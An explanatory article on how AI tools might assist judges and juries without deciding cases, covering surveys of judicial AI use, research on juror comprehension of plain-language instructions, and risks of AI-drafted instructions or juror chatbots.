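# AI support for judges and juries that leaves the decision to them

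## What judges and juries decide, and who already helps them

AI support for judges and juries is the use of artificial intelligence in the work leading up to a court's decision, which a human judge or jury still makes. A program may transcribe a hearing, put a legal rule into plain words, summarise a long case file, look for earlier cases on a point of law, or draft a ruling. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines by five US judges and a computer scientist for their colleagues, defines AI broadly as computer systems that "perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Most recent interest is in programs that write. What these programs could change depends on who decides what in a court and how much of the work other people already do for judges and juries.

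### Judge and jury

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with stealing a bicycle, and he says he mistook it for his own. In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear. After the evidence, the judge gives them jury instructions (called directions in England and Wales), which explain what the prosecution must prove for theft, including that the man meant to take something belonging to another person, and how sure the jurors must be. This required level of certainty is the standard of proof. It is "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases and only "more likely than not" in most civil cases.

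The jurors then withdraw to deliberate in private. They decide whether he took the bicycle and whether he believed it was his, then apply the law they have heard to those facts to reach a verdict. They normally give no reasons. The judge can stop a case before the jury decides if the evidence is too thin for any reasonable jury to convict, and in most places chooses the sentence afterwards, but the jury decides the verdict.

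For jury instructions, American judges usually start with a pattern instruction, a standard text with official approval, and adapt it to the case after hearing what the lawyers on both sides want in it. Many jurors understand the resulting instructions poorly.

In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both the facts and the law, and usually has to explain the result in writing. A US federal judge who tries a civil case alone must state the findings of fact separately from the conclusions of law, so that a court of appeal can check each. If an AI program misstates the law in a draft ruling, the losing side can find the mistake by reading the ruling, whereas if a program gives jurors a wrong idea of "reasonable doubt", nobody will see the error in the verdict because it is only a word or two long.

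Judges make most of their decisions without a trial. They rule on motions, which are requests by one side for an order. In a motion for summary judgment, for instance, one side asks the judge to decide the case from the written filings, arguing that no trial is needed. Judges also grant default judgments against defendants who never responded. Courts have tended to try AI first on this paperwork.

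### Clerks, memos and draft orders

Judges have long had help with their work. A law clerk is a lawyer who researches law and drafts documents for a judge. A US federal trial judge typically has two or three clerks, many of them recent graduates who stay a year or two. State trial courts more often employ research attorneys, who are permanent staff and may be shared by several judges. Many state judges have no such help.

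Before a hearing, the clerk may write a bench memo, an internal note with the facts, each side's arguments and often a recommendation. Afterward, the clerk may draft the order or opinion for the judge to correct and sign. Some courts give the parties a tentative ruling before the hearing, which staff often prepare and the judge may change once the lawyers have argued. In routine matters, lawyers commonly submit a proposed order for the judge to sign.

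Judges already sign words that other people wrote, and AI is now being used for work that people already do. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the Washington Post that his clerks used to spend half an hour to an hour building a case chronology that an AI tool now produces at once. For judges without staff, the tool may do work that a clerk would otherwise have done. One state judge, in the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), described losing a clerk to budget cuts and using AI to transcribe hearings and compare arguments with case law. In the ABA Journal, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana advises colleagues to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything, though how far that comparison holds is disputed.

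Jurors have no such staff. They can send the judge a written question, and judges routinely forbid them to look anything up for themselves.

### How the programs work, and how they go wrong

These programs are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write and answer in ordinary language. An LLM produces its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. By itself, it does not look anything up, so it can hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement as fact. An invented legal citation looks like a real one because citations have a fixed form (two names, a volume, a page, a year).

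In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of US federal judges (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), two judges describe errors made by AI tools. One said that a law clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was. The other said that a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. This kind of error is arguably worse for a court, because anyone can look up a case name in seconds, but checking who testified means going back to the transcript.

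Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system searches a set of documents, such as a database of court decisions or the file of one case, for passages that seem relevant. It passes them to the LLM with the question, and the LLM writes its answer from them, often with links so that the reader can check. Legal publishers build their research tools this way. RAG makes wholly fictitious cases less likely, but Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided, are harder to remove.

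Two human weaknesses matter as much. Anchoring is the pull of a first number, draft or view on a later judgment. In 2006, the psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack showed that even a dice roll can have this effect. They had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave about eight months on average, against about five for those who rolled a three. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

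Automation bias and anchoring need different remedies. A judge who reads every line of an AI draft and looks up every citation has dealt with automation bias, but may still be anchored because they never worked out their own answer without the draft.

### From transcription to judgment

The table lists tasks that courts might give to AI, ordered from those furthest from the outcome of the case to deciding the outcome itself.

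| Task | What the system produces | How an error could reach the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and scheduling | A written record of a hearing, a calendar | A misheard word changes the sense of testimony |
| Explaining settled law | A plain version of a rule that nobody disputes | Jurors apply a slightly different rule |
| Summarising | A short account or timeline of the file | The judge never learns of a fact that is missing from it |
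| Research | A list of statutes and cases, with what they say | The judge relies on a case that does not exist or says something else |
| Checking requirements | A list of the legal conditions that the papers meet or fail | A claim fails because the system misread a document |
| Drafting reasons | The text of a ruling for a result the judge has chosen | Arguments the judge never weighed become the court's reasons |
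| Suggesting an outcome | A recommended result | The judge adopts it without forming a separate view |
| Deciding | The result | Nobody stands between the error and the parties |

The order is rough. A summary ranks fairly low, but one that leaves out the only email proving the claim may settle the case. A task's place in the order can also depend on when it is done. The three judges Wu interviewed about drafting all said they decide first and let the tool write afterwards. If the tool writes before the judge decides, its draft is a suggested outcome with reasons attached.

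Lawmakers and courts have set different limits on AI in judicial work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law, which includes tools meant only for research. It also describes a 2025 policy of the Kerala High Court in India, which bars district courts from using generative tools for decision-making or legal reasoning but permits translation and administrative uses if someone verifies the output.

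Judges seem to sort tasks similarly. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites interviews in which German judges liked the idea of automating routine work but were more critical of software that calculates risk scores for individuals. Their example of routine work was issuing orders, which would count as drafting in the table. Handing over an order that decides a case is evidently very different from handing over one that only moves it along.

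### How many judges use AI

The survey by Jaitley and colleagues is the best count of AI use by judges in US federal courts. In December 2025 the researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges out of 1,738. Judge Rodriguez is a co-author. Of the 112 judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 5.4% used one daily and 17% weekly; the rest of the users did so monthly or rarely. The AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, was the most widely used at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%.

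Thirty percent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% used it to review documents. Two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, opinions and jury instructions, and 7.3% used it to draft things that stay out of the case file, such as letters and articles. Five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two said they used it to "make decisions", but the questionnaire had no follow-up question about what those two meant.

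The 22.3% response rate makes the 61.6% figure much less reliable. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias from the 390 judges who did not respond. The share in the whole sample would be 13.7% if none of those judges used AI and 91.4% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but nonrespondents could plausibly have used AI at half the rate of those who replied, which would put the true figure at around 38%. The bias could also run the other way, since a judge who uses ChatGPT on cases may prefer not to tell a researcher.

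The answers are also inconsistent. When asked about tasks instead of tools, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool. Fifteen judges ticked that statement after reporting that they used at least one tool, and three of them had reported weekly use. A fair reading of these self-reports is that about half of the respondents use AI, most of them occasionally.

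The judges knew less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. They reported that someone on staff used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, a higher share than that of judges who used it themselves, and a few said they didn't know what their clerks did. A fifth formally forbade AI in chambers, a third permitted it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Errors have already got past judges this way. In 2025, two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, had to correct rulings that contained invented material, which according to Wu they traced to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

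The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that does research for American courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed thirteen judges about generative AI for an hour each in October and November 2025. The judges sat in ten states, at every level from trial courts to courts of last resort. NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* explains that the interviewers chose early adopters, so the fact that all thirteen used generative AI doesn't show how common its use is among judges. All thirteen also said that judges must remain "the deciders".

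Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges used AI mostly for low-risk work, such as finding ideas for speeches, planning training events and taking notes of meetings. Some had also tried it for summaries, questions for oral argument, and drafts of opinions, the last only after deciding the case on their own. Several compared the tool to a judicial intern, to whom they give only questions whose general answer they already know. Several had stopped using it for legal research because checking the output took up the time it saved. In the federal survey, however, research is the most common use by far. Perhaps the federal judges use database tools that link to their sources, which makes checking quicker, but neither study tested this.

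Newer figures suggest that use is rising, though they measure different things. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reported that 17% of 443 state and local court professionals said their court was using generative AI. In the August 2026 edition of the same survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute reported that just over 10% of 116 respondents said their court had integrated AI into its operations. The lower figure is not evidence of a decline, because the question was stricter and the group much smaller.

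Individuals have gone ahead of their institutions. An overwhelming majority of the 116 used AI at work in some way, mostly through public tools like ChatGPT, and about half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research. Only 2% used it for scheduling, the safest task in the table. Evidently people take up AI where it writes well and saves them an afternoon, and distance from the outcome has little to do with it. (The institute belongs to a company that sells legal AI, which is worth bearing in mind with its forecasts of time saved, if less so with its counts.)

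Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are exploring AI for drafting jury instructions, and that one magistrate judge in Florida used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

Outside the United States, some of the evidence comes only from discussions. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held focus groups with British judges. According to Fontes, in *‘We rather like hanging around law libraries’*, twelve judges took part, five of them from the Supreme Court. That is enough to learn what senior judges hope for and worry about, but too few to estimate what percentage of judges share those views.

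In a 2024 study by Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, about half of judges and court staff reported some experience of generative AI, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable to the American 61.6%, because it includes staff and counts people who have tried a tool but not used it in judicial work.

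*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, December 2026) reported from the council's data that Brazilian judges' use of AI had risen sharply. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, so the parties to a case cannot count on the judge to tell them whether AI was used.

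## Why jurors misunderstand the law, and what clearer wording changes

Mock jurors typically understand 50% to 70% of the standard instructions they hear, according to a 2017 review by Baguley, McKimmie and Masser, psychologists at the University of Queensland. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises the review. An AI explanation of the law would have to improve jurors' comprehension, and most of what researchers know about how to do that comes from instructions that people rewrote by hand.

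### Why instructions are hard to follow

California judges and lawyers began writing pattern instructions in the 1930s and 1940s. Writing new instructions for each case was difficult, and a higher court could reverse a verdict over a wording error. Grixoni and Demir (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, report that pattern instructions saved time and considerably reduced appeals over wording. Pattern instructions also gave drafters a reason to keep any phrase that an appeal court had accepted, whether or not jurors could follow it.

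*Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982) traces misunderstanding to the grammar of the instructions, the way jurors receive them, and unfamiliar legal terms. All three appear in the Massachusetts instruction on the standard of proof in civil cases, which Randall analyzes in *How Just Is Justice?* (2019). Randall is a linguist who worked with the state's bar association on plain English versions.

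The Massachusetts instruction contains eleven passive verbs, none with a stated doer, so listeners have to work out who proves, weighs or considers. The sentence defining a preponderance of the evidence has "when considered and compared with any opposed to it" inserted before its verb, then continues for another two lines, with clauses nested four deep. Listeners can't go back to the start of the sentence as readers can.

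"Preponderance of the evidence" means that a claim is more likely true than not. Jurors hear the phrase three times before the judge defines it. Randall's *Tackling “Legalese”* cites a study of former jurors in which more than half thought it meant pondering the evidence slowly and carefully, or going to look at the exhibits. More than a quarter could not define "burden of proof" or "inference". Everyday words with a legal sense cause a different problem, because jurors may know the word "meet" but not understand what it means to meet a burden.

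The way instructions are delivered also makes them hard to follow. Judges usually read them all aloud at the end of the trial, which takes between half an hour and several hours. The written instructions in Michael Jackson's criminal trial ran to 98 pages. Jacqueline Connor, a Los Angeles judge, said of reading to juries, "I have known exactly the moment I have lost them." In a 2007 survey, juries in five states got no written copy, and in most states the whole jury shared one. Practice has improved since then, and the federal appeals court for the western states now recommends a copy for every juror.

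### Two sentences from California

California's old civil instructions told jurors about witnesses, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In 2003 the state replaced this with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

| Old wording | Why it is hard | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Failure of recollection" | Nouns replace the verbs "fail" and "recollect", so listeners must supply who forgets and what | "People … forget things" |
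| "is common" | It describes an abstract noun instead of something people do | "often" |
| "Innocent misrecollection" | "Misrecollection" is a very rare word, and again nobody does the misremembering | "make mistakes in what they remember" |
| "is not uncommon" | One negative sits inside another, and listeners have to cancel them out | "often", carried over from the first half |

Four of the ten words in the two old sentences are negative in form or meaning: "failure", "misrecollection", "not" and "uncommon". Neither sentence contains a legal term, so a glossary would not have helped. Length is not the problem either, since the new version is one word longer.

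The two versions differ slightly in meaning. The word "innocent" in the old version made it explicit that a witness who gets something wrong may still be honest, whereas jurors have to infer this from "mistakes" in the new one. "Often" is also a little stronger than "not uncommon". Neither difference would matter in most trials, though a lawyer whose main witness had muddled a date might prefer to keep the word "innocent".

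Another line in the same instruction needed only a change from passive to active voice. The old text ended a long clause about discrepancies in testimony with "should be considered by you", and the new text opens with "You should consider". Every other word stayed the same, so the rule could hardly have changed.

Many judges and lawyers worried that plain wording would lead to more reversals on appeal. In 2013 Bruce Greenlee, an official who worked on California's civil instructions, told Randall that there had been fewer than five reversals in about ten years, and that none involved plain language. This is reassuring, but it covers only civil cases in one state.

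### What plain wording does for understanding

Experiments on jury instructions can measure whether jurors recall an instruction, understand it or apply it correctly. A juror who recalls and understands an instruction may still reach the wrong verdict. For example, a judge may tell a juror that the plaintiff must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence. She recalls the rule if she can still repeat it in the jury room, and she understands it if she knows it requires "more likely than not". She applies it correctly if she finds for the plaintiff when she thinks the plaintiff's story is probably true but has some doubts.

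Charrow and Charrow began this line of research in 1979 by asking people to paraphrase California's standard civil jury instructions. Participants correctly restated only about half of the content. Paraphrasing tests recall as well as understanding, because people can't restate a sentence they have forgotten.

Elwork, Sales and Alfini tested whether rewriting jury instructions makes them easier to understand. In *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982), 314 people watched instructions on videotape, and an examiner then asked each person short questions about a juror's duties and the legal issues in the case. People who heard simplified instructions understood significantly more. But the complex instructions came from an actual trial and the simplified ones from a simulated trial, so the tapes may have differed in more than wording. The researchers predicted that drafting committees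 would not make their instructions clearer until appeal courts forced them to.

A clear instruction also has to be legally correct. In *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (1984), Severance, Greene and Loftus therefore asked judges to rate their plain versions of jury instructions, and the ratings were positive. The instructions covered reasonable doubt, criminal intent and the limited use of previous convictions.

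Randall's experiments give the most detail on where the gains come from. In the earlier one, 29 students heard six Massachusetts civil instructions, another 29 heard plain English versions, and both groups answered the same true/false questions. The largest gain was on the instruction about direct and circumstantial evidence, where correct answers rose from 61% to 82%. The old version told jurors to "draw reasonable inferences" from other facts. The new one describes a woman whose mailbox was empty when she left home and full when she came back, which is indirect evidence that the mailman delivered her mail. The new version has one passive verb instead of five, but is longer, at 150 words instead of 109. The experiment doesn't show whether the simpler grammar or the mailbox example helped more. Rewriting made little or no difference on the two instructions that students already understood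 well, with scores near 90%.

In the 2019 paper, Randall reports that plain English brought a small gain among 214 students, from 84.9% to 87.4%. But students are used to lectures, and nearly half of the Massachusetts jury pool has no education beyond high school. The gain was much larger among 389 people of more varied education who took part online. Those who only listened scored 67% with the old instructions and 79% with the plain ones. Those who could also read the text as they listened scored 80% with the old instructions and 85% with the plain ones. Giving people the old text to read helped about as much as rewriting it.

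These scores overstate how much participants understood, since guessing alone gets half of true/false questions right on average. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, a score of 67% means they knew the answers to about 34% of the questions, and 85% means about 70%. Participants also answered immediately after each instruction, whereas real jurors have to remember the first instruction after hearing all the others.

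Vega (2024), in *What Do You Mean By...?*, found a similar benefit in a criminal setting. Vega gave 212 people a self-defence case to read, with either standard or plain instructions. Those given the plain version reported understanding the instructions better, feeling more confident in that understanding and finding them easier to read.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Grixoni and Demir studied whether the way jurors receive an instruction still matters once the wording is plain. A senior Utah judge recorded seven of the state's plain-language civil instructions, which took about twelve minutes in all. Sixty students, in five groups of twelve, heard the recording and then decided five short scenarios as if they were jurors. The scenarios tested whether the students could apply the instructions, which the true/false questions did not.

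| How the group received the instructions | Text at hand during the test | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Listened only | No | 3.42 |
| Read while listening | No | 3.17 |
| Read while listening | Yes | 3.83 |
| Read first, then listened | No | 3.83 |
| Read first, then listened | Yes | 3.50 |

The groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario. This is weak evidence against Randall's finding, because groups of twelve are far too small to reveal a modest benefit and a written copy may help less when the wording is already plain.

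The students answered 71% of the scenarios correctly overall. Grixoni and Demir also coded whether the explanation for each answer rested on a correct reading of the relevant instruction. Their counts add up to 141 of 300 answers (47%) that were right for the right reason and another 65 that were right for a wrong reason. For example, one student correctly accepted the civil standard of proof "because everyone in the trial should be saying the truth", a reason unrelated to that standard.

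Some students found the right rule but could not apply it. One rule said that if a party destroys evidence, jurors may assume it was unfavourable to that party. A student with the text at hand quoted this rule and still could not say whether to assume that the missing evidence favoured the defendant. The hardest scenario was the only one that required students to combine several instructions and judge the evidence in light of their own experience. Only 25 of the 60 got it right, and 17 chose "don't know".

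The written copy raised students' confidence more than their accuracy. Students who read first and kept the text scored almost the same as those who only listened (3.50 and 3.42), but they rated the accuracy of their own answers higher (4.00 on average, against 2.75) and felt readier to serve on a jury. Asking jurors whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor way to measure whether it improved their understanding.

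### From understanding to the verdict

On a larger scale, Baguley, McKimmie and Masser studied whether jurors apply instructions, using 121 jury instructions from 75 published studies with 12,184 participants, almost three-quarters of them students. They coded each instruction for the difficulty of its language and of its legal concepts, its length, how much of it was supplementary material around the key principles, and whether participants received it in writing. They also coded whether its content mainly supported conviction or acquittal, reasoning that if jurors apply an instruction on, say, self-defence, their verdicts should lean towards the outcome it supports.

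Verdicts leaned that way when the concepts were simple and when there was little supplementary material. Simpler language alone made no such difference, nor did a shorter text or a written copy.

This may be consistent with Randall, which measured answers to questions about the law, while the review measured verdicts. Randall's rewriting also went beyond vocabulary, since the mailbox example makes the concept itself easier to understand. The review compares instructions from different studies about different crimes, so other differences between those studies could explain some of the pattern. Even so, it is some evidence that replacing long words with short ones is not enough. It recommends giving jurors a form with the questions they must decide and having them answer each one in writing.

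The review also found that shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, regardless of which side their content favored. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors who have less to think about may feel less doubt. If so, shortening an instruction could disadvantage a defendant even when every remaining sentence is accurate.

In a study by communication researcher Olivia Bullock, more than 1,000 people imagined serving on a jury and read testimony in a financial case. Half read a version with technical terms, and half read one with everyday words. *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the jargon group voted guilty more often, felt less sure of their own performance, and trusted the courts less. Bullock thinks people feel uneasy when words are hard to process and blame the unease on something else,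 in this case the defendant.

The jargon was in an expert's testimony, not the judge's instructions. Jargon in instructions probably also lowers confidence, since Vega found that confidence rose when instructions became easier. The increase in guilty votes may not carry over to instructions, because hard words in testimony about a fraud can make the defendant's conduct sound suspicious, whereas hard words in an instruction may obscure a rule that protects the defendant or one that helps the prosecution.

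The plain version also replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt transfers", one of the word pairs listed in Braccia's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*. This removed the word "fraudulent" in a case about fraud. Some of the difference in guilty votes may have come from that change rather than from ease of reading.

### When a clearer instruction states a different rule

Rewriting a jury instruction in plain language can also change the rule of law it states. The old Massachusetts instruction on the standard of proof required "an actual belief in the truth" of the plaintiff's claim. The plain version leaves this out and tells jurors to decide for whichever side has the stronger evidence, even if it is only slightly stronger. If both sides' evidence is poor, the plaintiff's is slightly better, and the juror believes neither story, the plaintiff loses under the old wording but wins under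 the new. A comprehension test might not reveal this change, because a juror can perfectly understand an instruction that states a different rule from the original.

A dispute over the wording of Colorado's reasonable-doubt instruction reached the state's supreme court. The old model instruction, which the state revised in 2022, described a reasonable doubt as one that would make reasonable people hesitate to act in important matters. Under the new wording, quoted in a case summary from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026), proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves jurors "firmly convinced of the defendant's guilt", and the prosecution has failed "if you think there is a real possibility that the defendant is not guilty". Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Schlehuber* describes one defendant's objections to the new text, which also dropped the "hesitate to act" phrase and a reminder that jurors could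 consider the lack of evidence.

"Real possibility" drew the most criticism. Jurors told to acquit only if they see a real possibility of innocence may start from guilt and wait for the defence to supply that possibility, although the law requires them to start from innocence. The state's court of appeals repeatedly upheld the instruction, reasoning that its two statements together give jurors a complete picture. Colorado Politics' *Second appeals judge voices concerns about new 'reasonable doubt' instruction* (2026) reports a dissent by Judge Daniel Taubman, who argued that removing "real possibility" would make the standard simpler and clearer.

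Lawyers for a defendant named Teran Sanchez arranged an experiment, *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Supreme Court appears OK with revised ‘reasonable doubt’ instruction* (2026), the researchers recruited 896 US citizens online, who read about a crime together with one of five instructions: the new Colorado text, the same text without the "real possibility" sentence, the old Colorado text, and two versions that courts had already held unconstitutional.

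The new text produced the highest share of guilty verdicts, but the researchers did not establish that the difference was more than chance. People were surer of guilt with the "real possibility" sentence than without it, and this difference was statistically significant. More than a third of participants thought the sentence put some burden of proof on the defence, though some of them would probably have made that mistake under any wording.

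In September 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the instruction is constitutional and does not lower the standard for conviction. *Colo. Justices OK Updated Model Jury Instructions* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the court found a typical juror would not be confused. That is compatible with the experiment, in which most people did not misread the sentence. But criminal juries commonly have twelve members, and if each had a one-in-three chance of misreading it, more than 99 in 100 juries would have at least one member who did. The others might correct the mistake during deliberation, or they might not notice it.

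## Using AI to explain the law to jurors

An LLM can rewrite a page of jury instructions in everyday English in a few seconds. Whether a court can safely give the result to jurors depends mostly on who reads it first. A judge could use AI to draft the instructions every juror receives, or a reply to a question from the jury. A court could also let jurors ask a chatbot their questions directly.

| Use of AI | Who sees the words before the jurors do | Can lawyers object? | What an appeal court would have |
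|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the instructions | The judge and the lawyers on both sides | Yes, before the judge reads them out | The final text, the objections and the judge's rulings on them |
| Drafting a reply to the jury's question | The judge, and the lawyers if the judge consults them | Yes, though often at short notice | The jury's note, the discussion in court and the reply |
| Answering jurors directly | Nobody | Only afterwards, if they find out | A log if the system keeps one, otherwise what jurors remember |

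### Drafting the instructions

The judge would start from a pattern instruction, because its wording has often survived appeals. The wording still needs checking, since the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, cautions that it does not adopt even its own model instructions as definitive. If a pattern instruction contains an error, an LLM that simplifies it accurately will reproduce the error.

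The judge or a clerk then gives the LLM the pattern text and asks for a plain version. In the case of the man who says he mistook someone else's bicycle for his own, the LLM might write, "A person commits theft if he takes a bicycle that belongs to someone else." This sentence is clear, but it would make him guilty because it leaves out the requirement that he meant to take another person's property. To catch such mistakes, someone has to list each element of the offence (each thing the prosecution must prove), find the words in the draft that state it, and check for anything the LLM has added.

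Next, the lawyers see the draft. The Ninth Circuit's *1. Preliminary Instructions* advises judges to work with the lawyers to prepare as complete a set of instructions as possible, as early as possible. The lawyers need more time with an AI draft because they can't assume that familiar phrases are still there. A copy that marks every departure from the pattern text would help. In the bicycle case, the defence lawyer would object at once. An American lawyer who misses an error at this stage usually finds it much harder to raise on appeal.

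The judge rules on the objections, approves a final text and delivers it to the jury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026), a standard civil instruction, jurors have a copy of the instructions in the jury room, and the judge can also give each juror a copy or show the instructions on a screen. Every juror gets the same text, and the AI is not used again in the case.

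Some federal judges were exploring AI for this kind of drafting by March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported, but they may not be using it much yet. In the federal survey three months earlier, almost none of the judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. In early advice to state courts, the National Center for State Courts' *AI and the Courts* (2024) recommended trying AI on internal documents before outward-facing ones, and jury instructions are among the most outward-facing documents a court produces.

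A slanted explanation of the law is harder to spot than one that leaves out a legal element. In Butler's *Reimagining justice* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gives the example of asking an LLM for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case. She says the answer may draw more on articles written from the employer's side because larger law firms publish more.

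### When an example resembles the case

Examples can make an abstract rule much easier to follow, but they can also slant an instruction. Here is an invented case. A woman sues a supermarket, saying that she slipped on water from a leaking freezer. The supermarket says the water came from a bottle she had dropped. Nobody saw where the water came from, but a repair record shows that the freezer leaked a month earlier. The judge asks an LLM to explain "more likely than not" with an everyday example, and it writes:

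> You come home and find a puddle on the kitchen floor next to the fridge. You did not see where the water came from, but the fridge has leaked before. It is more likely than not that the fridge has leaked again.

This example illustrates the standard of proof well enough. It also gives jurors a conclusion to draw from an earlier leak, which is the main point in dispute. The woman's lawyer could make the same argument in a closing speech, but here it would come from the judge. An example is more likely to resemble the case in this way if the judge has given the LLM the case file to make its examples relevant.

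Changing the subject of the example solves only part of the problem. If the puddle becomes a hole in a flower bed and the fridge becomes a dog that has dug holes before, jurors still learn that something that happened once has probably happened again. A safer version would contain no evidence: "If you think her account is even slightly more likely to be true than not, she has proved it. If you think the chances are equal, or you cannot decide, she has not." This wording favours neither side, but it lacks the concrete detail that may have helped the students who heard Randall's mailbox example.

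If the judge circulated the draft, the supermarket's lawyer would almost certainly object to the puddle example, but the lawyer would never hear of it if it came up in a juror's private conversation with a chatbot.

### Replying to a question from the jury

Even jurors with good instructions get stuck on what words mean. In November 2026, a juror's use of social media caused a mistrial in a Los Angeles County murder case. Another juror says in The Signal's *Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case* (2026) that the jury had argued over the meaning of "consciously" and "deliberately" instead of looking at the evidence. Jurors who disagree about a word can send the judge a note.

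The English Court of Appeal's judgment in *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* (2026) describes how a trial judge handled a jury's question about the law. In March 2025, the jury was considering charges against nine people over a plan by the climate protest group Just Stop Oil to get into Heathrow Airport. On the second day of deliberations, the jurors sent a note asking for help with their "route to verdict", a written series of questions for them to work through. They asked, "what is the meaning of intent?" The judge told the lawyers the question, kept back the parts of the note that revealed the jury's discussions, and talked through the possible answer with them.

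A judge could ask an LLM for a draft reply at that point and show it to the lawyers in the same way. A mistake would matter more than in the original instructions, because the jury has just revealed which word its verdict may depend on. The Heathrow defendants said that they wanted publicity and expected the police to stop them before they caused serious disruption. A draft saying that people intend any result they know might follow would have greatly weakened their defence. It would also have been wrong, because English law generally treats taking a known risk as recklessness, not intent. With the jury waiting, the lawyers might have had only a few minutes to notice the error.

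Jury notes can also contain secrets. An earlier note from the same jury revealed that one juror, sometimes joined by another, was holding out for acquittal, and the judge did not show it even to the lawyers. A clerk who pasted such a note into a public chatbot would be telling a technology company how the jury was divided, so the LLM should be given only the legal question.

### Letting jurors ask a chatbot

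No court appears to have given jurors a chatbot for questions about the law. With one, jurors could ask as many questions as they liked without waiting for the judge to answer a note, and a shy juror could ask about something everyone else seemed to understand. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot could work only from the judge's approved instructions, which would make it less likely to invent law.

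Even with a restricted source, a chatbot's wording would vary. If one juror asks "Can we convict if he probably did it?" and another asks "How sure do we have to be?", each gets a different explanation of reasonable doubt, and no lawyer has seen either. Colorado's supreme court had to rule on a single sentence about reasonable doubt, which lawyers on both sides could read, while a chatbot could produce a dozen such sentences in an afternoon.

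Without a log, nobody could find out whether the chatbot had misstated the law. A log would preserve the exact words for an appeal court, but it would also record what jurors were thinking. In England, intentionally disclosing a jury's deliberations is an offence, with exceptions such as reporting suspected misconduct, as the court office explained to a juror in the Heathrow case. Somebody would have to decide who may read the log and when.

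Jurors may also trust the answers too readily. In three experiments, *Objection Overruled!* (2024) compared legal advice from an LLM with advice from lawyers. When lay people did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the LLM's. They could tell the two apart better than chance, but far from perfectly. The study did not limit the length or complexity of the advice, so style may explain some of the preference. Jurors would know they were using a chatbot, which might make them warier, but they could well be less wary of an official court tool.

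A more modest tool would show jurors word-for-word passages from the judge's instructions and send every other question to the judge. As a search box, it would explain very little, but it could not change the law the judge had given them.

### What experiments have measured

No published trial appears to have tested AI-written instructions on real or mock jurors. Results from human rewriting can't replace such a trial because they are mixed. Plain versions helped in Randall's studies, but according to Palo Alto University, simplification has not always improved mock jurors' comprehension. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI explanations for other readers, most of which predate 2025 and used models now several generations old.

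*Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 136 people, 71 of them non-native speakers of English. Everyone read Wikipedia definitions of legal doctrines, and half also read a short story by GPT-4 illustrating each doctrine. Both groups then answered multiple-choice questions in which they had to pick the best description of the doctrine, predict the outcome of a new situation, or identify a limit or exception.

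| Readers | Type of question | Correct with definition only | Correct with definition and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Description | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Native speakers | Prediction | 78.8% | 74.4% |
| Native speakers | Limit or exception | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| Non-native speakers | Description | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| Non-native speakers | Prediction | 71.9% | 81.8% |
| Non-native speakers | Limit or exception | 68.7% | 84.7% |

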